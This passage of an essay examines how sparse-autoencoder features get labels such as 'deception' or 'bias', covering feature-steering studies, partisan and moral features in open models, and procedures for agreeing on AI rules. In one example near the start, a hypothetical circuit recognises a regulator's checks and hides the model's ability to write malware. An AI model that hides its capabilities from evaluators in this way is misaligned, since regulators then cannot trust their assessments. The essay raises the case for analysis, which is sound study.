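"Northfield" is an easy label to check, because a text either mentions the district or doesn't. Labels such as "deception" and "bias" also pass judgement. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, imagine three circuits that standard methods might all flag as deceptive, because each conceals information the model has:

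- One recognises a regulator's checks and hides the model's ability to write malware.
- One withholds the home addresses of public figures.
- One withholds diagnostic information from a person with sharp chest pain and tells her to seek emergency care.

Williams and colleagues would remove the circuit that hides malware and keep the other two. Most people would probably agree with keeping the one that deals with addresses, but some patients would say they have a right to hear the likely diagnosis as well as the advice.

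It isn't even clear that all three circuits deceive anyone. The standard philosophical definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Sending a patient to hospital need not give her any false belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. An SAE can't settle that disagreement, because people must first decide what inside a model would count as an intention.

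Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a model into parts. They think the best division depends on the purpose, such as controlling a model's output or detecting deception. This is a reasonable view for scientists, but SAEs trained from different starting points can learn different features, so in a dispute a company and its critics could each choose the set that suits their case.

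Stakeholders could also demand different standards of proof. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that what counts as a good explanation depends on how much precision the interpreter wants, and that researchers' practical aims influence the evidence they require. A campaigner looking for discrimination might investigate a feature whose label is right 70 per cent of the time, while a company defending itself in court would say that the label proves nothing.

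When people label a feature differently, they can sometimes test which label fits better. If one doctor says "chest pain" and another says "heart attack", they can try texts that mention only one of the two. Testing more texts won't settle the disagreement if people already agree on every text that activates the feature. For example, Anthropic has described a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers. Two people could agree on which texts activate it, yet one might call it "worry about jobs" and the other "prejudice against immigrants".

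A label that describes the texts without giving a verdict would avoid part of this problem. Another option is to keep every group's label, as Metzger and colleagues suggest for doctors. Williams and colleagues recommend using the vocabulary of ethics to decide what to change. People can ask how much a deception harms someone, whether it is for her own good, whether she has a right to know, and what she would normally expect. Williams and colleagues want developers to state their reasons so that others can challenge those reasons, and they don't think ethicists judge these cases better than other people do.

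### Anthropic's attempt to steer away bias

Even if people agreed on a label and on what to change, developers would still need to make that change without causing others. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet by steering 29 features, most of them related to social bias or politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's scores on tests of general and medical knowledge held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range worked for all 29 features.

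Within that range, some features had effects that people would not expect from their labels. Raising "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent, although the label might suggest less bias. It also increased the age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion made the model choose anti-abortion answers more often, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. The feature about immigrants taking jobs increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 per cent.

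The most promising features were "multiple perspectives" and "neutrality and impartiality", which tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested. Turning up "multiple perspectives" reduced the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test.

A group could vote unanimously to turn up a model's "neutrality" and then disagree about whether the result was neutral. When researchers turned up a feature for political neutrality, the share of anti-abortion answers rose from 32 to 50 per cent, and anti-immigration answers also became more common. Anthropic treats 50 per cent as neutral, but other people might say that a neutral model should refuse to choose, or match public opinion.

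The study used multiple-choice questions, with only ten sampled answers to each, and covered 29 features out of millions. Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

Ordinary prompts also had large effects and side effects. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) told Claude in plain English what views to hold. It chose anti-abortion answers 12.8 per cent of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 83 per cent when told that it generally opposed abortion. The same two prompts produced anti-immigration answers 16.3 and 51.5 per cent of the time, respectively. On this evidence, prompts are no more precise than features, but anyone can read a prompt and object to its wording.

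In a simpler case, researchers made a classifier trained on biased data less biased by removing features related to gender. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this task was too easy because features that respond only to particular words would have been enough. The moral question was also easy, since the researchers had already decided that gender should not affect the classification.

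### Political and moral features in open models

Later work on open models includes an example of one feature with two plausible labels. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) used a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text, found with a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. On 84 prompts, the chat version of the model averaged 0.169 along this direction, on the Republican side, but its answers on political subjects gave both sides.

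To explain the score, Tam trained an SAE on the model's activations for the tweets. About two-thirds of the score (0.114) was a constant that reflected the average tweet in the training data. Features added only 0.041, mostly from feature 32143. The 20 tweets that activated this feature most strongly shared a formal style, with numbered points and cited sources, though their subjects ranged from civil rights to Chinese military spending. Tam concludes that the feature represents this style, which the model had learned to use in its answers. An auditor might instead label the feature "Republican", because 18 of the tweets were by Republicans and 2 by Democrats.

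Tam's reading is plausible, but it rests on one person's inspection of the tweets. The steering experiments are inconclusive because the chat model stayed balanced even when Tam amplified a feature for attacks on President Biden. A better test would compare formal tweets by Democrats with informal ones by Republicans.

The model was easier to push before chat training. With the anti-Biden feature turned up, that earlier version called the federal government's diversity programmes "a joke". Tam argues that chat training taught the model not to express partisan views but left the underlying structure in place. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam had already pushed the chat model along the whole partisan direction. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable" when pushed to the left, and called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. In the second case,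 it also credited a real congressman with a quotation that Tam could not trace. Removing the direction didn't make the model reliably neutral either, as it then described the plan as "a step back for patient care".

People could accept all these results and still disagree about whether the chat model is neutral. One person might compare it to a good judge, who knows both parties' arguments and keeps her own politics out of her rulings. Another might say a model so easily pushed into propaganda was never neutral. Researchers could measure how often ordinary conversations push it that far, but they can't discover how much neutrality people should demand.

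Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts in 14 open models. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short scenarios to make a contrast vector for each foundation, then found the ten SAE features closest to it. GPT-5.1 described each feature based on texts that activated it, and people checked the descriptions. In one Llama model, the features for care included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress.

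In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten features changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire more than steering with the whole vector did. Steering also changed their answers about political ideology, in line with an established link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. Someone who wanted a model to show more respect for authority might therefore also make it more conservative.

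Yu and colleagues also found that chat training made care more distinct in one Llama model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral's model, but made all five foundations less distinct in a small Qwen model. The proposal needs shared facts like these, but they don't show which model has the better values. Liberals and conservatives may only learn why they prefer different models.

The five categories are open to dispute. Some psychologists think all moral judgements are based on perceived harm. Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence against that view, but they chose the categories in advance and built a vector for each, so the list did not come from the models. A recent revision of the theory behind the five categories also splits fairness into equality and proportionality. In Northfield, the residents might read a feature labelled "fairness" as equality, while the risk officer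 might read it as proportionality.

### Agreeing on rules instead

People who can't agree on values may still be able to agree on a fair way to choose rules. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that developers should not look for the one true moral theory and build it into AI. No existing theory seems to capture the whole truth about morality. Even if somebody found one that did, evidence and reason would not persuade everyone, because reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live. Building the theory into AI would therefore impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel considers three alternatives:

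- People with different beliefs might accept the same principles for different reasons. For example, some support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights protect people's welfare.
- People could ask which principles they would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might want it to benefit the worst-off.
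- People could combine their views, either by adding up preferences or through discussion and voting.

Ethical agreement is hard to reach. Rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Mathematical results show that no method of combining people's preferences can satisfy every reasonable condition. Agreement on principles can also be shallow. A review of 84 AI ethics documents, cited by Gabriel, found that they converged on five principles, including fairness, but differed substantially over what those principles meant. Some people apply fairness only to the process, for instance by requiring that a system be free of harmful bias, while others also apply it to outcomes, including who gains and who loses.

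The Northfield dispute has this form. If the residents lost a vote after a fair hearing, they could accept the decision as legitimate even if they still thought the bank's policy wrong, whereas seeing the feature more clearly would give them no reason to accept the decision.

Public input also has problems. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, AI companies have funded research on democracy that concentrates on deliberation and sortition, which means choosing citizens by lot. The essay argues that deliberation and sortition are only one part of a healthy democracy and have fallen short in practice, citing President Macron's citizens' assemblies in France. A company that ran such a panel could also ignore its advice. If trust is a moral relationship, as Amugongo and colleagues argue, the company's response to the panel may matter more than anything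 the panel learns about features.

### Checking that a model follows an agreed rule

Once people agree on a rule, features could help them check whether a model follows it. Suppose a citizens' panel decides that the bank may consider income and repayment history but not where an applicant lives. The bank can change the district in each application and see whether the decision changes. But the model might still infer the district from a school, a surname or an employer's name. Investigators could use an SAE to look for such clues, then test each one by editing the applications. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this kind of discovery. Finding no such clues would not prove that the model followed the rule.

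Features are more useful for checking rules about what a model may take into account than rules about outcomes, because two models can make the same decisions for different reasons. If the panel had required equal approval rates in every district, anyone with the bank's figures could have checked them without looking at features.

Developers could also check what a model learns to value during training. The reward models that score its answers usually reveal little about why one answer scored higher than another. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to make those scores easier to interpret. If a panel had asked for balanced political answers, such a tool might show whether training rewarded balance or only the formal style that Tam found.

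Gabriel adds that people must continue to support their principles after seeing them in practice. The panel might learn that the model relies more on irregular income without the district's name, and refuses many seasonal workers. Its members could then decide whether they still wanted the rule.
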